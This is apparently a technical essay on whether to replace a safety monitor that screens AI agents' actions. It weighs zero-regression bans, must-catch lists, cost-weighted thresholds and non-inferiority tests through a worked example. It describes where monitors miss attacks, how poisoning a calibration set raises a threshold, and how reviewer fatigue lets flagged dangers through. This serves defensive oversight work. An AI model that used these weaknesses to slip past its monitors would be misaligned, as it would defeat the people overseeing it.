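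Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) measured losses of this kind in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*. After an update, up to 3% to 6% of the malware that a detector had caught got past it, sometimes even when average performance improved. A few Android malware families dominate for years and keep producing variants, so attackers can reuse an old sample or change it slightly. Adding focal distillation to the updates cut these losses by up to half.

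The same can happen with deliberate attacks. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) showed that an image classifier can be harder to fool overall than its predecessor and still be fooled by manipulated images in cases where attacks on the predecessor had failed. A closer parallel is Apollo Research's test of Claude Code's strengthened classifier, which newly missed roughly 2% of attacks.

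The violations that a new model stops catching also tend to cluster in particular categories. On a set of GitHub discussions, Ma and colleagues found that 90% of the negative flips were in toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the set. Severe toxicity accounted for 54.1% of the toxic discussions but 66.7% of the flips among them. Llama Guard 4's near-total loss of sensitivity to violations of the EU's AI Act is an extreme example of this clustering.

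But the same argument also counts against keeping the incumbent. Its 50 misses are holes too, and attackers have had longer to find them. An operator who rejects B to avoid opening five holes leaves open 35 others that B would close. If catches aren't interchangeable, someone has to look at what kind of case each one is, but their differences alone are no reason to prefer old catches to new ones.

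Two other considerations do favor the old ones. A known incident has already happened, so there is no doubt that someone or something will attempt it. People may also have built other safeguards that depend on what the incumbent catches. Srivastava and colleagues describe a finance department that checks scanned receipts against a list of fake company names such as "G00gle llc.", spelled with zeros. If an update makes the text scanner read the zeros as letters, the name no longer matches the list and the fraud goes through, even if the new scanner is more accurate overall.

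### An unchanged monitor would usually fail

Suppose the incumbent reverses 1% of its flags when rerun on the same cases. If the reversals are independent, the chance that it repeats all 450 catches is 0.99^450, or about 1%. An operator who allows no loosened verdicts would therefore reject the incumbent as a replacement for itself about 99 times in 100.

Running each monitor several times and comparing the majority verdicts helps if every case is equally likely to be reversed. With a 1% chance of reversal per case, a majority of three runs raises the unchanged monitor's chance of passing from 1% to about 87%. In practice, reversals cluster on close calls. If they all come from nine cases on which the monitor is equally likely to give either verdict, the average chance of reversal is still 1%, but the chance of passing is 1 in 512, and taking a majority doesn't improve it. The operator has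 to compare how often each monitor flags these cases.

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, uses the reliable change index to tell real changes from run-to-run variation. Clinical psychologists use the same index to decide whether a patient has really improved. It is the change in a score divided by the standard error expected from repeated measurement, and a change counts as real if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Cacioli ran successive versions of two models ten times each on 2,000 multiple-choice questions. For the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, comparing a single run of each version marked 329 questions as changed, but 83 of those showed no reliable change over ten runs. The single-run comparison also missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed.

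Repeated runs reduce the effect of noise, but they don't necessarily make the ban easier to satisfy, because they also expose changes that a single run misses. They also leave some doubt. When Cacioli compared Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, the index classed 306 questions as reliably improved and 254 as reliably worse, for a net accuracy gain of 2.8 points. But randomly shuffling the version labels could produce that many deteriorations, so some of the 254 may not be real.

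### What zero losses can prove

A successor might keep all 450 catches and still lose some in service. The usual way to put a limit on this is to ask how high the true loss rate, p, could be before a clean result became unlikely:

(1 − p)^450 = 0.05

This gives p = 0.66%, so if the incumbent catches 10,000 dangerous actions a year, a successor with a perfect test result could still miss up to 66 of them. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit at about 3/n after n cases with no failures. Showing that the loss rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 catches without a loss, which is more than most operators can find. The limit also assumes that the 450 cases are a random sample of what the incumbent catches, which a collection of past incidents is not.

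Any rule based on a sample has this problem, and a test with no losses does give a lower upper limit on the loss rate than a test with a few. The ban has a worse flaw, though, because it is easier to pass when the test is smaller. If the operator tested B on 45 of the incumbent's catches, picked at random from the 450, B would lose none of them 59% of the time. On ten catches, even A would pass about 24% of the time. On a large test set, the ban also rejects some very good successors. One that loses only 1 catch in 1,000 has a 36% chance of failing on 450.

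An operator can prevent some of this by fixing in advance the size of the test set and the loss rate that a clean result must rule out. But an operator who does this has accepted that some loss rate above zero is tolerable, and a test with a stated margin would express that more directly.

### Missing labels and wrong labels

Without reference labels, an operator can only ban every loosened verdict, dangerous or not. Successors A and B then fail by almost the same amount, with 100 and 105 loosened verdicts. Labeling those 205 verdicts is enough to separate the two, so the remedy takes little work in this case.

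A single wrong label can also decide the outcome. Suppose a successor clears 100 of the incumbent's false alarms, as B does, but keeps all 450 of its catches. If labelers mistake 1% of harmless cases for dangerous ones, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 100 cleared alarms will be mislabeled as dangerous and counted as a lost catch. The ban would then reject the successor even though it had cleared only false alarms.

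A lost catch should therefore be re-examined before the new model is rejected. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on regression tests for models that predict how a physical scene will unfold, likewise treats a newly failing test as a reason to inspect, not as proof of a fault. Re-examining five apparent lost catches takes an afternoon.

### The ratchet

If every flag must persist, even when it is wrong, each new monitor has to repeat all its predecessor's flags on the test set and may add more. The number of false alarms can therefore never fall. The incumbent in the worked example has 190. If each replacement keeps the old ones and adds 160, as B does, there will be 350 after one replacement, 510 after two and 670 after three, and the false-alarm rate will rise from 2.00% to 7.05%. Later monitors would probably add fewer, since the harmless cases most easily mistaken for dangerous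 ones get flagged first.

Limiting the ban to cases whose reference labels are dangerous removes the ratchet, but the ban still favors monitors that flag more. A monitor that flags everything loses no catches, so it passes under either reading of the ban. Each replacement must also keep every catch that any earlier monitor made on the test set, and the easiest way for a developer to do that is to lower the threshold for flagging. The ban needs a separate limit on false alarms, or it will favor monitors that raise so many that people learn to ignore them.

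### Flagging whatever either monitor flags

There is one way to guarantee that no flag disappears, which is to keep the incumbent running next to the successor and flag a case if either monitor flags it. With B, the results are:

| | Incumbent | Successor B | Either one flags |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dangerous cases flagged | 450 | 480 | 485 |
| Harmless cases flagged | 190 | 250 | 350 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 96% | 97% |
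| False-alarm rate | 2.00% | 2.63% | 3.68% |

The pair catches 5 more dangerous cases than B alone but raises 100 more false alarms, or 20 for each extra catch. On live traffic where only 0.1% of cases are dangerous, the same rates would mean about 1,050 false alarms for each extra catch. Pairing the incumbent with A gives the same results as the incumbent alone, because A flags nothing that the incumbent doesn't already flag.

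The operator also has to pay for two models. Calling the incumbent only when the successor passes a case would save only about 7% of the incumbent's calls, because B passes 9,270 of the 10,000 cases. More importantly, the arrangement ends when the provider retires the incumbent's model, so with a rented model it can cover a transition of some weeks or months. Only an operator who holds the weights can continue it for longer.

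A variant intended to use less computation would consult the old model only on the cases where the new one is most likely to have regressed. Sheng and Lu tried this by sending the 10% of inputs with the highest estimated risk of regression back to the old model. In three trials, signals that compared the two models' outputs caught between 27% and 31% of the negative flips. Accuracy clearly improved in only one trial, however, because the old model also undid some of the new one's corrections. Those signals require both models to process every input, so they would save a monitor's operator very little computation.

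Another option is to let the successor overrule some of the incumbent's flags. In *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates*, Träuble, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) keep an old prediction unless the new one is more probable by a set factor, which reflects how much worse a negative flip is than a positive one. With a factor of ten, B can overrule the incumbent in the worked example, because 100 of the flagged cases it passes are harmless and 5 are dangerous, which gives odds of 20 to 1. The incumbent's flag stands when A passes a case, since the odds that the case is harmless are only 40 to 60. This policy is more sensible than guaranteeing every flag, but someone has to choose the factor.

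### A short must-catch list

Zero tolerance makes sense for a short list of cases that the monitor must always catch. Each entry should be a confirmed incident or a danger that everyone on the team agrees is severe, such as an agent deleting a production database or sending out customers' passwords. Most of the objections to zero tolerance are weaker for a list like this. With only a few dozen entries, people can check every label and the operator can run each case many times. The sample size matters less because the list isn't meant to estimate a rate. The list contains no harmless cases, so it can't preserve old false alarms.

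The list can include incidents the incumbent missed. Those are often the ones an operator most wants to prevent from recurring, and a ban defined by the incumbent's flags would leave them out.

Each entry on the must-catch list should also come with several variants. Ghiani and colleagues note that antivirus programs use signatures, exact fingerprints of known malware, alongside machine learning. A signature gives the same verdict every time but fails when an attacker changes the file slightly. Similarly, an operator can use a fixed rule outside the model to block exact repeats of a known command, whatever model is in use, and use the must-catch list to test whether the successor recognizes the same act in different words.

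Repeated runs matter most here, because an agent or attacker may try more than once. If a monitor flags a severe case 80% of the time, a majority vote will usually count it as caught, but someone who tries three times has a 49% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic's guide to agent tests describes a stricter measure for situations like this, pass^k, which is the probability of succeeding in all k runs. An agent with a 75% success rate passes three runs in a row only 42% of the time.

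However, automatically rejecting the successor after any miss would bring back the noise problem. With 30 cases and five runs each, a monitor that flags each case 99% of the time has only a 22% chance of completing all 150 runs without a miss. A two-step rule avoids this problem. After any miss, a person reads the case and runs it about 20 more times, and the successor fails if it misses the case more often than a limit fixed beforehand. If the successor misses a case 20% of the time, five initial runs will reveal the problem about two times in three, and ten will reveal it nearly nine times in ten, so ten runs are better where the budget allows.

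The list has to stay short because the chance of a spurious failure grows with every entry. It helps to record who added each case and why, and to remove cases when the policy changes. Under this rule, B's five lost catches no longer disqualify it automatically. If one of them is on the list, the operator has to fix the prompt or add a fixed rule and test again. If none of them is, someone should still read all five to see whether they have anything in common.

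## Weighing a missed danger against a false alarm

A must-catch list covers only a few dozen severe cases. Over the whole test set, Successor B catches 30 more dangerous cases than the incumbent and raises 60 more false alarms. Successor A misses 60 more dangerous cases than the incumbent and raises 40 fewer false alarms. Whether either successor is worth adopting on these results depends on how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm, and the weighted-cost rule requires the operator to state this as a number.

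### From a cost matrix to a threshold

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, starts from a cost matrix, which lists what each verdict costs in each situation. For a monitor, the simplest version is:

| | Harmless case | Dangerous case |
|---|---:|---:|
| Monitor flags | 1 | 0 |
| Monitor passes | 0 | c |

This section measures harm in false alarms, and counts one miss as being as bad as c of them. Harm can include more than lost money. Elkan's examples include wasted time and the severity of an illness.

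Suppose the monitor gives a probability p that a case is dangerous, and that this probability is calibrated, so that about 10% of the cases it puts at 10% really are dangerous. Flagging then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × 1, and passing has an expected cost of p × c. Flagging is cheaper when

p > 1/(1 + c)

If a miss is as bad as 9 false alarms, the monitor should flag any case with more than a 10% chance of being dangerous. If a miss is as bad as 99 false alarms, the threshold falls to 1%, so the monitor should flag even some cases that are almost certainly harmless.

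Assigning zero loss to a correct flag is questionable, because if a person reads every flag, the reading takes just as long when the case turns out to be dangerous. Elkan found a similar mistake in a well-known dataset on bank loans. Refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same cash whether or not the applicant would have repaid, yet the published matrix gave the two refusals different costs. If a review counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of L, both entries in the monitor's "flags" row should be 1. Then c is the difference between the loss from missing a danger and the loss from catching it, so c = L − 1.

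*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) gives an example in dollars for a monitor that looks for errors in drafted replies. A miss costs $50, and a false alarm costs $0.42 because a senior agent has to review a correct draft. The cost ratio c is therefore about 119, and the threshold is about 0.8%. With errors in 2% of drafts, having no monitor costs $1,000 per 1,000 queries, compared with $8.96 for the best configuration. The best configuration depends on both the cost ratio and the error rate.

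### Pricing the two successors

With a price for each error, the expected cost per case is

prevalence × miss rate × miss cost + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate × alarm cost

Over the 10,000 test cases, this comes to 50c + 190 for the incumbent, 110c + 150 for Successor A and 20c + 250 for Successor B. B's total is lower than the incumbent's when c is above 2, and A's is lower than the incumbent's only when c is below about 0.67. Hardly anyone would consider a missed danger less serious than a false alarm, so B seems to be the right choice based on the test set.

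But 5% of the test cases are dangerous, a far higher share than in live traffic. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding trajectories over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate-severity alert, many of them from deliberate tests, and none triggered the highest level. The alert count excludes any danger the monitor missed, but it suggests that 1 in 10,000 is not too low an estimate of the prevalence of dangerous cases.

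At that prevalence, a million actions include 100 dangerous ones. B would catch 96 of them and raise about 26,300 false alarms, while the incumbent would catch 90 and raise 20,000. B's 6 extra catches would come with 6,315 extra false alarms, so B is worth installing only if a miss is more than about 1,050 times as harmful as a false alarm.

The monitors' error rates are the same in both calculations. What differs is the number of harmless cases per dangerous one, which is 19 in the test set and 9,999 in the traffic. That is 526 times as many, and every break-even price rises by the same factor:

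| Cheapest option | Range of c, test set | Range of c, live traffic |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pass everything | below 0.38 | below 202 |
| Successor A | 0.38 to 0.67 | 202 to 351 |
| Incumbent | 0.67 to 2 | 351 to 1,053 |
| Successor B | 2 to 463 | 1,053 to 243,000 |
| Flag everything | above 463 | above 243,000 |

An operator who thinks a miss is 300 times as bad as a false alarm would choose B based on the test-set figures but A based on the live figures, which reflect the errors the operator will actually face.

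Medical researchers correct for this by weighting each case by the inverse of its chance of entering the sample. If the 500 dangerous cases are all that occurred in 5 million actions, and the 9,500 harmless ones are a random sample of the rest, each harmless case represents about 526 harmless actions. If the operator deliberately added hard harmless cases, those need their own, smaller weight. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* (Rentroia-Pacheco, Bellomo and colleagues, 2024) recommends this weighting and tests it on a breast cancer model. In the full population, the ratio of observed to expected cancers was 1.69. In samples enriched with cancer cases, it was 18.38 without weights and 1.68 with them.

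Probabilities need the same correction. Elkan derives a formula equivalent to multiplying the odds of danger by the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old. If a 50% probability is correct when 5% of cases are dangerous, it falls to 0.19% when 1 in 10,000 are. The formula assumes that dangerous cases look the same in both settings, and that harmless ones do too.

### Three verdicts instead of two

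Some monitors have a middle verdict between safe and unsafe. Qwen3Guard can label a case "controversial", and the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a strict mode that counts such cases as unsafe and a loose mode that counts them as safe. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) criticizes this approach because users must accept or reject all the uncertain cases together, and offers an adjustable threshold instead. A middle verdict is more useful if it has its own response, such as sending the case to a person.

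Suppose we assign a loss of 1 to each review, 5 to blocking a harmless action, and 200 to passing a dangerous one. If reviewers catch 90% of the dangerous cases they see, the average loss from sending a dangerous case to review is 1 + 0.1 × 200 = 21.

| Verdict and response | Harmless case | Dangerous case |
|---|---:|---:|
| Safe: let it run | 0 | 200 |
| Suspicious: a person reviews it | 1 | 21 |
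| Dangerous: block it | 5 | 0 |

Comparing the rows in pairs gives two thresholds for the probability of danger. Passing has the lowest expected loss below 0.56%, review between 0.56% and 16%, and blocking above 16%.

The matrix also gives the added penalty for each change of verdict. When a successor moves a dangerous case from "dangerous" to "suspicious", the penalty rises by 21, and moving it from "suspicious" to "safe" adds another 179. Both changes loosen the verdict by one step, so a measure that counted steps would treat them alike. To compare two monitors, the operator counts each monitor's cases in each of the six cells, reweights the counts to match live traffic, multiplies each by its cell's penalty and adds up the results.

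### A ceiling instead of a price

An operator who doesn't want to weight the two kinds of error against each other can limit one and minimize the other. This approach is called Neyman–Pearson classification, after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) contrasts it with cost-sensitive learning, which also treats the two errors differently but doesn't guarantee a limit on either. The non-inferiority margin is the same type of constraint, since it limits how much sensitivity the replacement model can lose.

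A 2% ceiling on false alarms disqualifies B, and the incumbent beats A because it catches more. With a 3% ceiling, all three qualify and B wins. The choice of ceiling matters as much as the choice of how many false alarms to treat as equal to one miss, and it implies a limit on that number even if nobody calculates it. An operator who rejects B for exceeding 2% is acting as if a miss is less bad than 1,053 false alarms.

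Because the ceilings apply to rates, the verdict doesn't depend on how common dangerous actions are. That helps when nobody knows how common they are, but it doesn't show the workload false alarms will create. A 3% ceiling on false alarms permits about 30,000 of them in a million actions, whether 50,000 of those actions are dangerous or 100.

Sometimes no threshold keeps both misses and false alarms below their ceilings. Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, therefore allow a third verdict, "undecided", and look for the rule that meets both ceilings with the fewest undecided cases. They calculate each error rate only among cases that get a definite verdict, because otherwise a classifier could keep its error rates low by rarely deciding. For example, if a monitor sent 400 of 500 dangerous cases to review as undecided and passed 20, its miss rate would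 be 20%, not 4%.

### Net benefit over a range of prices

People on the same team may disagree about c, so it helps to report results for a range of values. Doctors have the same problem when they decide whom to biopsy. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) explain a measure called net benefit, which in the terms used here is

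net benefit = prevalence × sensitivity − (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate / c

It always ranks monitors in the same order as expected cost, but its unit is easier to grasp. A net benefit of 70 per million actions means that the monitor is worth as much as one that catches 70 dangers and never raises a false alarm. The table gives net benefit per million actions at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000:

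| Miss cost c | Incumbent | Successor A | Successor B | Pass everything |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | −110.0 | −79.9 | −167.1 | 0 |
| 300 | 23.3 | 25.4 | 8.3 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 70.0 | 62.2 | 69.7 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 80.0 | 70.1 | 82.8 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 88.0 | 76.4 | 93.4 | 0 |

A decision curve plots these figures against the threshold probability 1/(1 + c). If one monitor is best at every value of c that reasonable people would defend, they don't need to agree on c. Here the curves for the incumbent and B cross near c = 1,050, but the two are only 0.3 catches apart at c = 1,000, so an operator whose c is close to the crossing point loses little by choosing the wrong monitor.

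The range of costs considered for a miss has to be wide enough. *DATUM* (2026), which presents a system for spatial reasoning with language models, plots expected cost as a miss goes from 1 to 200 times the cost of a manual review. On the live traffic in the worked example, switching the monitor off would have a lower expected cost than running it everywhere in that range.

In *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models*, Quintana, Schmid and colleagues (2025) split a scale with three ordered levels of danger into yes-or-no questions, draw a curve for each, and average the results, weighted by importance. A monitor's operator could similarly draw one curve for "suspicious or worse" and another for "dangerous".

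The difference at c = 2,000 is only 2.8 catches per million actions, and a test set with 500 dangerous cases might not be enough to show that it is real. In *Decision curve analysis*, Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues (2023) argue that this shouldn't matter when a decision can't wait. Someone who must catch a train and has seen one bus arrive in time on 70% of trips and another on 67% should take the first, even if the difference isn't statistically significant. In their biopsy example, a prediction model did better in a study of 600 patients, but a study would have to be four or five times larger to have a reasonable chance of showing a statistically significant advantage. This reasoning suits an operator whose incumbent model retires in January, but one who can keep the incumbent running can collect more labels first.

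### Re-setting the threshold before comparing

All these comparisons treat each monitor's threshold as fixed. But a successor's default threshold depends on how its developer happened to build it, and Shire and Kim's frozen thresholds show how much the effect of an old setting can change on a new model. Successor A flags only cases that the incumbent also flags, as the incumbent itself would with a stricter threshold. Lowering A's threshold might recover most of the 60 catches it lost.

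Adjusting B's threshold can also make it unnecessary to decide how many false alarms a missed danger is worth. Suppose that raising the threshold removed 60 false alarms but missed 15 more dangerous cases. B would then catch 465 dangerous cases to the incumbent's 450, with 190 false alarms each, and would be better however the two errors were weighted.

Monitors that perform about equally at their default settings can differ widely when held to the same limit on false alarms. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) compared their own safety classifier with seven other models. At default settings, the classifier and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash were nearly tied on harmful requests, with F1 scores of 88.8% and 88.5%. When each could flag at most 5% of safe requests, the classifier caught 78.6% of the harmful ones and DeepSeek caught 46.6%. The scores of reasoning models cluster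 near 0 or 1, so a threshold high enough to remove the false alarms also causes them to miss many harmful requests. But Ovalle and colleagues set the 5% thresholds on the benchmark itself, which makes each model look slightly better than it would on new cases. They advise users to choose thresholds using a labeled sample of their own conversations.

That sample should be separate from the test set. An operator who wants to hold false alarms to 2% can score 1,000 harmless cases with the successor and set the threshold so that at most 12 exceed it. This gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below 2%. Tong and colleagues use the binomial distribution to find this cut-off. Allowing 20 cases, or 2% of the sample, would be too lenient, because a sample is roughly as likely to understate the true rate as to overstate it. In their simulation, matching the sample's rate to the intended ceiling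 led to a true rate above that ceiling about half the time.

The method needs at least log δ / log(1 − α) cases, where α is the ceiling and δ is the accepted chance of exceeding it. With a 5% chance, a 5% ceiling requires 59 cases and a 2% ceiling requires 149. To cap misses instead, the operator needs the same number of dangerous cases.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies both this kind of guarantee and a weaker one, under which the false-alarm rate stays below the ceiling on average over many calibration samples. The weaker version would let 19 of the 1,000 cases exceed the threshold. On conversations in which people attacked a language model, the paper's thresholds kept Llama Guard's false alarms under the ceiling, but Llama Guard caught fewer than 80% of the unsafe conversations, because choosing a threshold doesn't improve how well a score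 separates safe conversations from unsafe ones.

The calibration cases also have to be safe from tampering. Shire and Kim reset their probes' thresholds on 1,000 stored harmless prompts, aiming for 1% false alarms, then tested what would happen if an attacker added harmful prompts to the store. Adding ten, chosen for their high scores, left the probes flagging at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. The threshold sits at about the tenth-highest score, so those ten prompts push it up to their own level.

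If the operator prefers weighting missed dangers against false alarms to setting a ceiling, the calibration set needs both dangerous and harmless cases, and the best threshold is the one with the lowest reweighted loss. When the monitor's probabilities are too extreme, choosing the threshold this way is safer than setting it to 1/(1 + c). Elkan gives the same advice for naive Bayes, a type of classifier whose probabilities are often too close to 0 or 1 even though it tends to rank cases correctly.

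An LLM judge that answers only "flag" or "pass" has no threshold to adjust, but changing its instructions can have a similar effect. Claude Code's classifier runs in two stages with nearly the same prompt. The first stage is instructed to err on the side of blocking. The second receives only what the first flagged and is instructed to reason carefully. Anthropic measured a false alarm rate of 8.5% and a miss rate of 6.6% for the first stage alone, and 0.4% and 17% for the two stages together. An operator can write a few versions of the instructions, from strict to lenient, and choose among them based on their results on the calibration set.

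### When reviewers can't keep up

If people have to read the flags, a false alarm does more harm once there are more flags than they can read. A fixed weight for false alarms ignores this. Suppose an agent takes 30,000 actions a day and the review team can read 600 flags. The incumbent raises about 600 and Successor B about 790. If the team reads B's flags in no particular order, it gets to only about three-quarters of them, so the share of dangers that anyone acts on falls from 96% to about 73%. With the incumbent, that share stays near 90%. Installing the more sensitive monitor would therefore let more dangers through, and the cost formula would not show this for any value of c.

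Most of those flags would be false, too. The LLM judge tested in *StepShield* (2026) had a sensitivity of 95.4% and a false-alarm rate of 5.6%. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, about one in 590 of its alerts would be correct.

People also read less carefully as they see more requests. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate didn't change with session length. Some of the drop may occur because people who click quickly get through more prompts, and so make up more of the testers late in a session. But Claude Code's ordinary users behave similarly. They approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they evidently can refuse. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off.

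Inattention on this scale would make the middle verdict in the three-level matrix useless. If reviewers catch only 13.6% of dangerous cases, as the testers did overall, sending them a case never has the lowest expected loss, whatever the probability that the case is dangerous. It can have the lowest expected loss only if they catch more than about 21%. Reviewers who know that a monitor has flagged a case may well do better than testers clicking through routine prompts, but the operator should measure their catch rate by planting known dangerous cases in the queue.

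*ScopeJudge* (2026), which tests judges that approve or stop the actions of hacking agents, cites approval fatigue as a reason not to choose a judge by its best F1 score alone. It recommends two settings, one that keeps sensitivity high at low cost and another that raises sensitivity as far as possible before false alarms become too frequent. For an operator with a fixed review team, the simplest protection is to cap the number of flags per day and set the replacement model's threshold to meet that cap. If the monitor gives scores, the team can also review the highest-scoring flags first.

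### Catastrophes and small savings

Weighing misses against false alarms rarely requires an exact figure for the harm a catastrophe would do, although the most common objection to weighing them is that nobody knows that figure. To choose between the incumbent and B on live traffic, the operator only needs to know whether a miss is worse than about 1,050 false alarms. If a false alarm just makes the agent retry once, as it usually does in Claude Code, many operators could answer that without much thought.

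Any setting of a monitor implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, even if nobody states it. For example, Anthropic could have run the first stage of its classifier alone, which misses fewer dangerous actions than the full pipeline but raises more false alarms. If 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous, choosing the full pipeline makes sense only if a miss is less than about 7,800 times as bad as a false alarm. That figure is rough because the miss rates come from just 52 dangerous actions.

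The objection is stronger when dangers differ greatly in severity, because c is then an average over very different events. In Elkan's example of credit card fraud, the cost of approving a fraudulent payment varies with the size of the payment. A monitor's operator can similarly give each kind of harm its own weight. B gains 35 catches and loses 5. If one of those 5 is more than 31 times as harmful as an ordinary miss, B's gain on dangerous cases disappears.

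Weighting misses against false alarms stops being useful when c is very large. Once c passes about 243,000 on live traffic, flagging everything gives the lowest weighted loss. For a monitor that blocks actions, that means not running the agent.

Weighting all misses equally also means that enough avoided false alarms can outweigh a severe miss. If one miss counts as much as 1,000 false alarms (c = 1,000), a replacement model that raises 1,001 fewer false alarms but lets through one deletion of a production database counts as an improvement. That is correct if 1,000 is the right weight for that deletion, but a weight chosen for ordinary misses won't be right for a severe one.

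The worst harms need a fixed limit that no gain elsewhere can offset. Claude Code's auto mode has such limits, which Anthropic calls "hard denies". For example, its classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who really wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. An operator can apply rules like these to the worst harms and weigh missed dangers against false alarms only for the rest.

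## Testing that detection has not fallen by more than a set margin

In the worked example, Successor B catches 480 of the 500 dangerous cases and the incumbent catches 450, but another 500 cases would have given somewhat different counts. The fourth candidate rule, non-inferior detection, allows for this by requiring the results to rule out, at a stated confidence level, a fall in sensitivity as large as the margin. Medical regulators accept similar tests for new drugs and have published detailed advice on choosing the margin.

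### Why some drug trials aim for "not much worse"

The simplest way to show that a drug works is to compare it with a placebo. This is usually unethical if an existing treatment prevents death or lasting injury, because the placebo group would go without it. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) describes the alternative of comparing the new drug with an established one, called the active control.

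In a placebo trial, researchers start from the null hypothesis that the drug has no benefit, and the data have to refute it. In a non-inferiority trial, they start from the hypothesis that the new drug is unacceptably worse. If C is the effect of the control, T the effect of the new drug and M the margin, the two hypotheses are:

- null hypothesis: C − T ≥ M
- alternative: C − T < M

The new drug passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for C − T lies below M. A drug that is worse by exactly M will pass only 2.5% of the time. This test reverses the usual hypotheses by assuming the new drug is worse by at least M unless the data show otherwise, so a small trial with a wide interval will usually fail.

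The FDA distinguishes two margins. M1 is the control's entire effect compared with a placebo, so a drug that is worse than the control by less than M1 must have some effect of its own. M2 is the largest clinically acceptable loss, and it can't exceed M1. For example, earlier trials had shown that the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase reduced deaths after a heart attack by 2.6 percentage points. The lower confidence limit of that estimate, 2.1 points, became M1. A new drug had to preserve at least half of that benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. A trial of reteplase ruled out a mortality increase that large, and the drug won approval.

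M1 comes from old trials, so this reasoning works only if the control is as effective in the new trial as it was in the old ones. The FDA calls this the constancy assumption. The assumption is doubtful for ACE inhibitors, a class of heart drugs, because doctors now combine them with other drugs that patients in the original trials did not take.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) published a draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* in late 2025. The consultation ended on May 31, 2026, and the EMA's website still listed the document as a draft in August. The draft distinguishes absolute efficacy (the drug is better than a placebo) from relative efficacy (the drug is not worse than the established one by more than a clinically acceptable amount). To show relative efficacy, researchers have to justify the margin by what the loss would mean for patients.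 Preserving a fixed fraction of the old drug's effect is not enough, because losing half of a very large effect could do great harm.

The agencies disagree about whether a new drug's other advantages can justify a wider margin. The FDA may allow one if, for example, the drug has fewer serious side effects. Under the EMA's draft, assumed advantages can't justify a wider margin, but they count in the overall decision once the trial has demonstrated them. The EMA's approach suits monitors better. A successor's main advantage is often its price, and if that could justify a wider margin, it would be too easy to keep widening the margin until the cheaper model passed.

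### From patients to test cases

For a monitor, the incumbent is the active control, and the placebo is a monitor that passes everything, which has a sensitivity of zero by definition. M1 is therefore the incumbent's whole sensitivity, or 90 points in the worked example. Heart-disease trials usually require a new treatment to preserve half of the effect, but that rule would allow a successor to catch only 45% of dangerous cases. M1 therefore doesn't help in choosing a margin, which has to be based on M2.

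Knowing how much harm the incumbent prevents would be more useful, but measuring that would require comparing similar agents with and without a monitor. An operator is unlikely to have run such an experiment, so there may be no past trial to derive a margin from.

An operator has an advantage over a medical researcher because both monitors can judge every case, while most patients in a trial receive only one of the two drugs. According to *Compbdt* (Roldán-Nofuentes, 2020), this paired design is the most efficient way to compare two diagnostic tests because it reduces the effect of differences between individuals. Suppose a successor has the same 90% sensitivity as the incumbent but gives a different verdict on 4% of dangerous cases. If the operator tested the monitors on separate sets, each set would need 4.5 times as many cases as a shared set to give the same precision.

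Pairing also makes the constancy assumption unnecessary, because the operator measures the incumbent's sensitivity on the current cases. The operator needs the assumption again if the provider has retired the incumbent's model and only an old sensitivity figure remains, like the one that misled Musgrove and colleagues about their heart-monitor software.

The FDA warns that sloppy work tends to make an ordinary clinical trial fail, because it hides a real benefit, but can make a non-inferiority trial succeed, because it hides a real loss. Sloppy labeling has the same effect when a monitor is tested. If labelers mistake 1% of harmless cases for dangerous ones, the worked example gains about 95 "dangerous" cases, and every monitor lets nearly all of them through. Successor A's 12-point loss then looks like a 10-point loss. A test set that is too easy also hides losses.

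### The paired test

Let b be the number of lost catches, g the number of gained catches and n the number of dangerous cases. The change in sensitivity is (g − b)/n, as before, and its standard error is

√(b + g − (b − g)²/n) / n

The standard error measures how much the change would vary from one sample of cases to another. It grows with the number of changed verdicts, even when gains and losses cancel out. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the measured change to 1.96 above it, and the successor passes if the lower end is above −M. The same formulas work for false alarms, with new alarms as g, cleared alarms as b and harmless cases as n. An increase in false alarms is bad, so the upper end has to be below the margin.

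| Change in percentage points | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Successor A, sensitivity | −12.0 | 1.45 | −14.8 to −9.2 |
| Successor B, sensitivity | +6.0 | 1.24 | +3.6 to +8.4 |
| Successor A, false-alarm rate | −0.42 | 0.07 | −0.55 to −0.29 |
| Successor B, false-alarm rate | +0.63 | 0.17 | +0.30 to +0.96 |

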